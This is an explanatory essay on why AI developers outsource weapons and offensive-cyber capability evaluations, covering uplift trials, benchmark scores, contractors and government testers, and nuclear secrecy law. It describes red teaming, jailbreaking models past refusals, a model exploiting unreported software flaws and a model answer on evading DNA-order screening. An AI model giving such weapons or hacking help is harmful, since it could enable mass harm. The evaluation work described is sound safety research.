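# Why frontier AI developers outsource weapons and offensive-cyber expertise

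## What developers hand to outside specialists and what they keep

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Before releasing a new model, they usually run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do, or help a person do, something that could cause mass harm. Two of the main subjects are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and offensive cyber, which means breaking into computer systems. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that capabilities in these two fields trigger stricter safeguards under nearly all of AI companies' published safety policies.

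Developers do some of this testing with their own staff and give some to outside specialists, meaning people or organizations with weapons or hacking expertise that the developer does not employ. For example, a consultancy may write exam questions about pathogens, or a non-profit may probe a model for a week before its release. Developers give some reasons for outsourcing, and observers infer others. Which of these reasons are plausible depends largely on which parts of the work developers outsource.

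### The steps of an evaluation

Most weapons evaluations aim to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. A model that only repeats textbook information gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Zhang lists three main methods. In an automated assessment, the developer gives the model a fixed set of questions or computer tasks and scores the output, often by machine. In red teaming, experts act as adversaries to find out what harmful help the model will give. In a human uplift trial, two groups of people attempt the same task, but only one group has the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, automated tests take a few days, while full red teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks. The institute, a government body that tests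 models, therefore aims to use the quick tests to decide whether the slow ones are worth starting.

Released models refuse most openly dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about the model's knowledge. Developers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. The AI Security Institute lists access to such a version as one condition for a good evaluation. Developers publish the results they consider safe to share in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

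The work has six steps, whatever the method. The first is to describe the threat, including who the attacker is, what they already know, and where a model might help them. The second is to turn that description into tasks and a rubric that lists what a good answer contains. The remaining steps are to run the model, grade its output, interpret the grades against a baseline or threshold, and decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Zhang complains that developers often leave the description of the attacker implicit, so nobody can say exactly what a score means or compare it with another company's.

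Some of these steps require much more weapons expertise than others. Writing a rubric for a virology protocol takes a virologist, but a software engineer can run a thousand questions through a model. At the AI Security Institute, domain experts write the rubrics, a language model does the grading, and staff calibrate its grades against those of human experts. The rubric contains part of the specialist's knowledge, so whoever holds it can reuse it without calling the specialist back.

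### Anthropic's acquisition trial of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic described a human uplift trial on biological weapons in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Public accounts of such trials were rare. That July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewed seven developers and listed only one trial, which was Anthropic's.

Anthropic wrote its own description of the threat. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models by AI Safety Level (ASL). A model needs the stricter ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a CBRN weapon. Anthropic measured this help against what the tools of 2023 allowed. But consultations with outside biodefence experts informed the focus on non-experts, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take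 LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The trial involved no laboratory work. Anthropic contracted the participants, who played the role of the attacker, through Sepal AI and Mercor, two firms that supply skilled workers for AI training and testing. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The weapons expertise came from the consultancy Deloitte, which graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps of acquisition. Anthropic refers to "Deloitte's updated rubric", so the firm seems to have helped develop the rubric too. Anthropic also used the updated rubric to restate the uplift from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as 1.53 times.

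The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reports uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 fell below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic found the result too close to the threshold to rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections.

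That caution looks reasonable. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have yielded an uplift of only 4 times, and no model could have reached the fivefold threshold in this trial. A model could have crossed the lower threshold of 2.8 times, and Opus 4 came close. The groups were also small, which made the result too imprecise to settle the decision by itself, whoever did the grading. Anthropic gives the control group's score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If that is the margin on the average, moving the control score alone to either end of it puts the uplift from Opus 4 at 1.7 or 5.3 times.

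Besides the trial, Anthropic used two long-form virology tasks, which it developed with help from SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit), Deloitte and Signature Science (a scientific contractor). The tasks require an AI agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools, to design both a workflow for acquiring a pathogen and the accompanying laboratory protocols, and to get every subtask right. Anthropic took a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 capability and one above 80% as ruling it in; scores in between required further evaluation. Over five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%.

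Opus 4 scored just below the threshold for concern in the trial and just above the threshold for danger on one virology task. Anthropic took neither result as final and said it had not determined whether the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution and Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 standard. Its Frontier Red Team wrote up the evidence, a second internal team criticised the write-up, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. Outside specialists came closest to that decision in a separate exercise, in which Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days red teaming the models and reported on whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Anthropic could have overruled their advice.

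Outside firms supplied the test subjects, the scores and much of the technical content, while Anthropic described the threat, interpreted the results and made the decision itself. For a set of computational biology tasks from Faculty.ai, however, outside partners also helped set the upper and lower thresholds, which partly determine how the results are interpreted.

The marks could prove little in any case. Anthropic calls text-based trials imperfect proxies, because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and seldom write down. In a 2024 pilot with eight people in a real laboratory, the company saw no uplift, though the protocols were basic and the participants without the model also did surprisingly well. Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models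 can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but still thought the ASL-3 precaution was largely justified. More skilled grading would not have fixed this weakness in the evidence, because the text-based trial included no laboratory work.

Anthropic relied much less on outside specialists where it had the expertise itself. To test whether the same two models could automate AI research, it built most of the harder tasks in-house and surveyed its own researchers. By contrast, it ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on the British and American government institutes. For nuclear risks, it relied on a US nuclear agency.

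In more recent practice, developers keep specialists' knowledge in the form of tests they can run themselves. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic reports that it ran most evaluations in-house. These included the long-form virology tasks and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory work. But once models score too well on a test for it to be useful, developers need specialists again to help create new ones. By May 2025 Anthropic already considered the SecureBio test saturated, since even an older Claude model had beaten the average expert score of 22.1%. By 2026 the most important threshold was whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading experts a team would need to create a novel weapon. To assess this, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company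 Dyno Therapeutics on two tests of biological sequence design, and compared the model's results on one of them with those of 57 human participants. A further exercise with Frontier Design Group paired five biologists who held doctorates with experts in using language models, and independent specialists graded the result.

### Contractors, independent evaluators and government testers

"Outside specialist" covers three kinds of relationship. A contractor is paid to do work the developer specifies, as Deloitte was when it graded the acquisition plans. An independent evaluator chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions, whether or not it is paid. A government tester is a public body such as the AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

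SecureBio's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example of independent testing. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions with the filter on biological content switched off. It ran its own benchmarks, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. SecureBio wrote its own conclusion, in which it considered the model's potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning a critical concern. In its statement of principles, SecureBio insists on choosing its own methods and controlling the analysis.

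Yet SecureBio also helped to build the virology tasks for Anthropic, which then set the thresholds and drew the conclusions. It has supplied developers with training datasets, and with lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*). The same organisation can therefore be a contractor on one job and an independent evaluator on another. A system card that only names a partner doesn't show which role it played.

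Government testers differ from other testers mainly in the information they have. The AI Security Institute argues that state-backed evaluators can draw on national security knowledge when they design tests, and Anthropic concedes that governments have expertise that companies lack on the plans and intentions of hostile actors. Governments also test cyber capabilities. In July 2026, Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations of its own for Claude Opus 5, alongside the AI Security Institute's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

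OpenAI divides the field differently, by type of work. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) the company describes three forms:

- Independent evaluation is open-ended testing in which an outside team applies its own methods and arrives at its own claim about a capability.
- Methodology review leaves the experiments to OpenAI and asks outsiders to criticise the methods and evidence, as happened with the open-weight model gpt-oss.
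- Expert probing puts specialists in front of the model and collects their judgements in structured surveys. For GPT-5, a panel tried out biological scenarios of its own on a helpful-only model and scored how far the model would help an expert compared with a novice.

Independent evaluation corresponds to the independent evaluator's role. Expert probing is closer to contract work but doesn't match it exactly, because the experts invent the scenarios, while OpenAI sets the form of their answers and decides what to conclude from the scores. OpenAI also distinguishes probing from red teaming, a term it reserves for attacks on particular safeguards. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute use "red teaming" for capability testing as well as for such attacks, so different system cards could use different names for the same work.

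Hiring in-house experts and commissioning audits are both easily confused with outsourcing. A developer that hires a virologist keeps that knowledge in the company for later tests. Anthropic does this too, and its 2026 panels included both internal and external experts. An audit examines a case that the developer has already made. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to examine Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research and development was very low. Its original review found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR was checking Anthropic's reasoning, whereas Deloitte had been producing evidence for Anthropic to use in its reasoning. OpenAI's methodology review is closer to auditing than to outsourcing.

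### Stated and inferred reasons

The reason developers give most readily for using outside specialists is credibility. OpenAI writes that outside assessments validate its safety claims, guard against blind spots and foster trust. It also praises its partners' expertise, but does not claim that it was unable to hire such people. The explanation that specialists are scarce is mostly an inference. Legal limits are a stated reason in one field, nuclear weapons, where Anthropic explains that the government agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance to protect sensitive information. It is also largely an inference that developers want to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge among their own staff. The closest statement is Anthropic's remark that SecureBio's questions on harmless organisms test creative biology without creating significant information hazards (risks from spreading true information).

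A company's stated reasons for outsourcing are weak evidence by themselves, because wanting an independent view sounds better in public than being unable to find anyone. It is safer to ask what developers would do if each reason were the real one.

| Reason | Stated or inferred | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity: too few people have the expertise | Mostly inferred | Several developers share the same suppliers, and they hire specialists where these can be had | Developers go outside even where they could easily hire |
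| Legal limits: the law restricts some information | Stated for nuclear weapons | Developers turn to authorised bodies, and only in restricted fields | Developers outsource just as much where the law leaves them free |
| Containment: dangerous knowledge is safer in few hands | Mostly inferred | Developers receive scores but not test items | Developers hold the questions and the answers |
| Credibility: an outside name makes a safety claim more believable | Stated | Developers name the outsiders, who repeat work that the developer could do itself | Outsiders stay anonymous, or work only where the developer lacks the skill |

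The expectations overlap, so a practice that fits one reason may have another cause. SecureBio keeps the solutions to its private tests from developers and gives them only summary scores. This fits containment, but SecureBio says the summary scores are meant to stop developers from tuning their models to specific tasks, and an examiner in a harmless subject would use them for the same reason.

Developers' use of the same suppliers is also ambiguous evidence that expertise is scarce. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model cards or risk frameworks. In cyber, a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute shows that Anthropic developed challenges with the security firm Irregular and that OpenAI used an outside assessment by the same firm under its earlier name, Pattern Labs. Scarcity would explain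 this overlap well, but so would a wish for scores that outsiders can compare across companies. The same comparison lists an in-house suite among Google DeepMind's cyber tests, so at least one developer has found people who can write such tests.

The four reasons are easiest to tell apart in evaluations that don't involve weapons. OpenAI has had outside groups evaluate its models for AI self-improvement and long-horizon autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks unaided. An AI company already has staff who understand AI research, and neither secrecy law nor fear of spreading weapons knowledge prevents them from doing these evaluations themselves. Only credibility explains why OpenAI used outside groups.

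## The shortage of virologists and exploit developers

An AI company has no obvious reason to employ a virologist. It may also lack exploit developers, the hackers who turn a flaw in software into a working attack. Perhaps developers go outside simply because too few such people exist. The argument for this explanation has four premises:

1. Good tests of weapons and hacking capabilities require tacit knowledge.
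2. Few people have that knowledge.
3. Each developer needs many sub-specialties, but each of them only for short periods.
4. Sharing specialists is therefore cheaper than employing them.

Companies hire people with rare skills, including AI researchers, when they have enough work to keep them busy. Rarity alone would therefore not lead a company to outsource. The explanation for outsourcing depends most on how much work an AI developer has for each specialist.

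### Tacit knowledge in the tests

According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model. They first worked out which information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be, since causing harm often requires many correct pieces of information. They then learned to jailbreak the model, or get it past its refusals, and assessed its answers. Anthropic concluded that, for each field, subject experts and language-model experts would need to spend 100 hours or more with the models.

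The experts found that the model could sometimes give expert-level answers, though not often in most areas. That finding is now mainly of historical interest because the models of 2023 are obsolete. But Anthropic was already trying to turn the experts' judgement into automated tests.

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counts it among the three most common public biology benchmarks. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. SecureBio recruited people with at least a year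 of graduate-level research experience, and they had just under six years on average. Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322, including 221 with an image. It also left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

To set a baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions only from their stated areas of expertise, and they averaged 22.1%. The format makes high scores difficult. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts taking such benchmarks see four to ten statements per question and must select all the correct ones. They have 15 to 30 minutes per question and can use any resource except language models and colleagues. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts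 and a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand. The official answers also reflect a consensus among several virologists, which individual experts were worse at identifying than SecureBio had expected.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025), Justen tested 27 models from November 2022 to April 2025 and found that the best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. Scores have since risen further, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

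| Test-taker | VCT score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release (April 2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 56% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 57.8% | SecureBio, as OpenAI reports |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 59% | Anthropic |

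The scores near the bottom of the table are too close to rank. Anthropic ran the test itself and reported the best result from several versions of Opus 5, including a helpful-only one. Astra's figure excludes the questions it refused to answer.

Writing the VCT took tacit knowledge, since the questions had to pass expert review and be hard to answer with a web search. But a developer can run the finished test without a virologist on staff. The knowledge may also be less tacit than it looks. SecureBio suggests that models have pieced it together from papers, online forums and patents, where anyone able to read them all could have found it.

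Hacking tests depend less on expert graders than virology tests do, because a computer can verify at once that an exploit works, whereas showing that a virology protocol works takes a laboratory. ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI used on Astra, contains 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Software checks how far the model gets on each, from reaching the faulty code to running any program on the target. Automatic graders can fail, but OpenAI evidently had the hacking expertise to fix one. It found that the public grader for another benchmark did not reliably detect whether an exploit used the intended flaw, and it built a better one.

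### How many people have the knowledge

Firm figures on the number of virologists are hard to find. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) refers to "a few hundred virologists from top virology programs" but gives no source. According to the article, the number might be small because researchers who work with dangerous pathogens such as SARS or H5N1 influenza need special training, security clearances and an approved facility before they can begin to acquire practical skills. Reliable figures on the number and pay of exploit developers are even harder to find.

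How scarce experts are also depends on the work a developer needs done. SecureBio accepted question-writers with only one year of graduate research, and found many by email or at a virology conference. Its AI team tripled during 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe, so a non-profit could fill these jobs too. People who know how a state would build a weapon must be much rarer. Yet Anthropic wrote in 2023 that there was "already a wealth of expertise" in national security communities. If that is right, such experts exist, but many already work for governments or under government restrictions.

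It is plausible that few people have experience with dangerous pathogens or weapons programmes, but doubtful that few know ordinary laboratory virology. AI companies would have the same trouble hiring if enough experts existed but few were willing to work for them, though better pay or more interesting work could fix that.

### Many specialties for short periods

There is better evidence that developers need specialists only briefly. Anthropic's 2023 project took 150 hours, which is less than four weeks of full-time work for one person. The three SecureBio scientists who questioned GPT-5.5 for 22 hours had 36 years of laboratory experience between them, in fields from neurovirology and immunity to gut microbes and bacterial evolution. A developer that wanted the same range of expertise on staff would have had to employ three people for conversations that took less than three working days.

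Demand for these experts also varies by model. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Claude Opus 5, because the model did not exceed the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5. The company held no expert red-teaming sessions or trials with human participants, and did no dedicated red teaming for chemical weapons. A virologist hired only to question models would have had little work to do during this evaluation.

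The system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how many specialties a developer may need for a single release. OpenAI tested practical laboratory knowledge by having doctoral-level scientists write out 52 procedures they had used and compose three questions on each about mistakes in performing it. Twelve other experts with doctorates took the test to provide a baseline. Dyno Therapeutics supplied a test on the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy. Velocity Bio, a company that runs measurements for drug discovery, supplied unpublished data on 411 mutations of a human protein. An academic collaborator contributed measurements of how three bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells, and another test used an unpublished experiment on viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts to help set thresholds for the tests that use unpublished data.

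Several of these suppliers provided something that a developer could not get by hiring experts. OpenAI could hire a coronavirus researcher, but it would still need unpublished experimental results, because published answers might have been in the model's training data.

### What sharing saves

A rough calculation shows how much short engagements matter. It assumes that a specialist costs $270,000 a year, excluding taxes, benefits and recruitment, and that each developer needs four weeks of testing a year. The salary is about what Anthropic has offered for weapons-related jobs. If n developers share the specialist, one week of use costs C / (n × w), where C is the specialist's annual cost and w is the number of weeks each developer needs.

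A developer that employs the specialist alone pays $270,000 / 4, or $67,500 per week of testing. Five developers that share the specialist through a supplier pay $270,000 / 20, or $13,500 per week. The supplier could charge several times its staff costs and still be cheaper than employing the specialist alone.

However, this calculation assumes that the employee does nothing useful in the remaining weeks. If a working year has 45 weeks, each week costs $6,000. If the employee spends 41 of those weeks on other work that is worth its full cost, a week of testing costs the developer only $6,000, which is less than the shared price. The two arrangements cost the same when the other work is worth about 88% of its cost, so sharing saves money only if the developer cannot find enough useful work for the specialist between tests.

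Sharing tests probably saves more than sharing experts. Virologists had to write the VCT only once, and running it on another model takes little work by comparison. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio now licenses its evaluations to several developers, and SecureBio publishes scores for models from nine companies. Developers also don't pay the full cost. SecureBio has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, and it charges some companies for the costs of an assessment while accepting no funding for others. Developers also share suppliers of hacking tests, such as Irregular. They have some choice of supplier, though. xAI supplements its internal biology tests with work by another outside evaluator, LatchBio.

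### Why rich companies do not simply hire

The savings are small next to the cost of training a model. Ten specialists at $270,000 each would cost $2.7 million a year. Reflection AI, a newer developer, used about 10,500 processors for four weeks in just one stage of training its first open-weight model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At an assumed and deliberately low price of one dollar per processor per hour, that stage would have cost about $7 million. A company with that budget could afford to keep ten specialists idle for most of the year if it thought their advice important.

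Developers have begun to advertise for weapons experts. In March 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* reported an opening at Anthropic for a policy manager on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and a similar job at OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* describes further vacancies at Anthropic for enforcement analysts, who work to keep users from getting help with weapons or crime, including one post on radiological and nuclear harms and another on chemicals and explosives. The pay is in the mid- to upper-$200,000s, and Anthropic wants practical expertise in fields such as biology and explosives rather than programming skill. OpenAI offered up to $445,000 in base salary for a post studying chemical and biological dangers.

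These vacancies weaken the claim that developers cannot employ such people, though an advertisement does not show that anyone suitable applied. The high pay could mean that experts are scarce, or only that AI companies pay well. The kind of work on offer is more informative, because an enforcement analyst has misuse to deal with every week, whether or not the company is about to release a model. So Anthropic is hiring weapons experts for the sort of continuous work that makes an employee cheaper than a shared specialist. It can also use them for testing, and it says that it regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test models before release.

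Developers have enough hacking work to employ their own teams, but in biology they rely more on outside experts. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes hacking challenges that Anthropic custom-built to make sure the model had not seen them in training. Anthropic also worked with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 machines, and one of its own researchers helped develop the software tools that models used to attack them. For biology, the same account describes work with outside biodefence experts and a VCT score. OpenAI shows a similar pattern with Astra. Its staff built two of the hacking benchmarks and tested the model against browsers and operating systems with strong defences. In biology, it relied on outsiders for much of the expert knowledge and experimental data, although its own subject-matter experts helped set some earlier thresholds.

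One likely reason for the difference is that a software company needs security specialists anyway, to protect its own systems. Another is that hackers can practise on the company's computers, while virologists need a laboratory for practical work. Scarcity does not explain every use of outsiders, however. OpenAI also had Irregular test Astra's hacking skills, even though OpenAI had a capable team itself. It may have wanted extra help or an independent opinion.

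The best reply to the objection is that a few hires would still leave most sub-specialties uncovered. In the VCT's baseline, virologists working within their own areas matched the agreed answers on only about a fifth of the questions. Even allowing for the strict marking, one virologist could not have written or checked the whole test. In SecureBio's account, a virologist recalls going to several colleagues for help with failed experiments, because each had spent years on variations of one technique. Developers could hire one generalist who knows whom to ask, but the specialists that person consulted would still come from outside.

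The economic argument for outsourcing is therefore strongest for narrow biological specialties, which a developer needs for a few days at a time. It is weak for hacking, and for any biologist whom the company can keep busy with safeguards. Even where outsourcing saves money, the time it saves probably matters more. A developer that has a week to test a model would have little chance of hiring a specialist in bat coronaviruses in that time.

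### When models outscore the experts

The VCT was meant to compare models with human experts, but it is now barely useful for that. Anthropic still treats a score above the virologists' average as notable, but Opus 5 scored more than two and a half times that average. OpenAI's test of laboratory mistakes has a similar problem. Its threshold is 36.4%, the level of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.4% even with refusals counted against it. OpenAI is considering retiring the test.

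An expert's answer key also becomes harder to trust. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer. If a model is usually better than a single virologist at identifying what virologists agree on, asking one more virologist will not settle which answer is correct.

Experts are still needed even when models can help them. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, but that human input remained necessary because the model's judgement and perspective were limited. Experts were also needed to assess an answer that a helpful-only version of Astra gave in a test of whether models can evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The answer was the first that SecureBio had seen receive full credit on both scoring criteria. But OpenAI reports that SecureBio's reviewers had doubts about its efficiency and reliability,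 which the criteria had not captured, and that SecureBio was therefore uncertain whether the method would be practical.

Developers have responded partly by looking for rarer experts. SecureBio's World-Class Bio test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, beating every human who had taken it. The 57 human participants in Anthropic's RNA design test with Dyno came from the top of the American labour market for machine learning in biology, yet one of Opus 5's eight attempts beat the best of them at predicting the properties of the top sequences. Fewer people are able to write each harder test, so the shortage of top experts worsens even as developers need fewer ordinary virologists.

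Another response is to replace the experts' answers with measurements. In the three new biological tests that OpenAI introduced with Astra, the model has to predict the results of real experiments. Astra missed the threshold on all three. Its best score on the coronavirus test was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI has also retired a DNA design test in which other AI models scored the answers, partly because it would become hard to tell whether a model was really improving or just imitating the scoring models' mistakes. Experts now mainly choose experiments that are relevant to real threats and decide what score should cause concern. OpenAI admits that the thresholds are difficult to set and calls its approach preliminary.

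Newly discovered flaws provide a steady supply of new hacking tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects it had learned some of the flaws in training, so it built a version from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. While attempting that version, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model still did not succeed against fully hardened targets, so testers also have harder problems to give it.

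Biology has no ready supply of fresh test answers, because they come from laboratory experiments. Someone has to run each experiment and keep the results unpublished until the model has taken the test. As models overtake the experts, the shortage that matters to developers is shifting from people to unpublished data. Hiring more virologists would not end that shortage unless the company also gave them a laboratory.

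## Legal limits on classified and controlled information

If the law forbids a developer to hold the information a test requires, the developer has to send the model to someone who may lawfully hold it. Hiring a specialist can usually make up for missing expertise, but it does not remove this legal barrier. Testing related to nuclear weapons comes close to this situation. In biology, chemistry and hacking, American law mostly restricts materials and actions rather than information, so a developer could lawfully do most of the testing itself.

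### Restricted Data and the "born secret" doctrine

Nuclear weapons information is secret from the start, while most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it. The Act applies even to unmarked documents, regardless of who wrote them or how the writer obtained the information.

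Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons design is classified from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen creates it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

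The criminal penalties depend on the person's state of mind. Someone who communicates or receives Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation, or if they have reason to believe the data will be used to do either. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment for those who act with intent and ten years for those who only have reason to believe. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to break the Act.

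A developer that tests its model in good faith does not intend to injure anyone. "Reason to believe" is a lower standard, and AI companies have made it easier to meet by warning publicly that their models might soon help people build weapons. Zhang and Henderson quote an October 2024 warning from Anthropic and suggest that a court could hold such statements against a developer.

They rely mainly on *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland had written an article on the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*, drawing on interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was in the public domain but argued that the article disclosed "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, with some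 apprehension. He seems to have taken the magazine's "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the article could do harm.

Morland had assembled public facts, and that was enough for an injunction. Language models also combine facts from many public texts, so Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a developer would be liable if its model explained how to build a bomb, even from public sources. In their view, a company that keeps the model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers are born secret. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall them, and the weights themselves may be Restricted Data.

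"High chance" seems too strong, because the case produced only a preliminary ruling by one district judge. The government dropped it within months, after a newspaper printed a similar account, and no appeals court ruled on the injunction. The constitutional obstacle is also large. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), courts presume that an order against publication is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A chatbot's half-correct summary of declassified reports probably wouldn't meet that test, though a hydrogen bomb design might.

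Even a developer that expects to win in court can have good reason to involve the government, because working with the Energy Department beforehand costs less than litigation. An injunction could delay a release worth billions of dollars, and the department can subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs.

### Why a company cannot mark the answers

The practical obstacle is more important than the threat of prosecution. Suppose a helpful-only model gives a detailed answer about part of a nuclear weapon. An engineer without a security clearance can compare it with books, papers and declassified reports. If the answer differs from them, the engineer can't tell whether the model has made a mistake or has worked out something the government keeps secret. Uplift tests are meant to find the second kind of answer, and only someone who knows the classified truth can recognise it. An answer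 that agrees with public sources on every point may still be harmful, since Morland's article shows that the combination can be sensitive when the parts are not.

The company can't simply send the answer to the government and ask whether it is right. Confirming a correct answer would reveal a secret to people without clearances, and rejecting a wrong one would help them narrow the search. After enough questions, they would have the design. This is why Anthropic receives only the high-level metrics and guidance mentioned earlier.

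Hiring a former weapons designer would solve little, because the designer's duty of secrecy continues after they leave the job. They could not tell colleagues why an answer was dangerous or write the correct answer into a rubric. A company also cannot give its own staff security clearances, because a government agency has to sponsor and vet them. A developer that sells its models to defence agencies may well employ some people with clearances, but they could discuss the answers only on approved premises, with others who have the right clearance and a need to know.

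A developer cannot run a complete test for nuclear risk without the government. The Atomic Energy Act does not require developers to test, so a developer could skip the test or write one from public information, which would miss the most important cases.

### Anthropic's work with the NNSA

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the tests took place in a top-secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in one before. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic's existing cloud partner, helped the company prepare Claude for government use. The NNSA later tested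 Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that was to run until February 2025.

Both sides gave the government's expertise as the reason. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said that the federal government had unique expertise for evaluating certain national security risks. Wendin Smith of the NNSA said much the same of her agency. Neither mentioned the Atomic Energy Act in her statement, but the law is a large part of why the expertise is unique, because it stops the people who have that expertise from taking it elsewhere.

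Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found. The White House evidently wanted more such tests. An October 2024 national security memorandum gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek to develop rapid tests of nuclear and radiological risks, with infrastructure that could handle Restricted Data.

After a year of red teaming, the partners moved from measuring the risk to guarding against it. They built a classifier, an automatic labeller similar to a spam filter, that tells worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic describes how the work went:

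1. The NNSA used its red teaming to draw up a list of nuclear risk indicators, written at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
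4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

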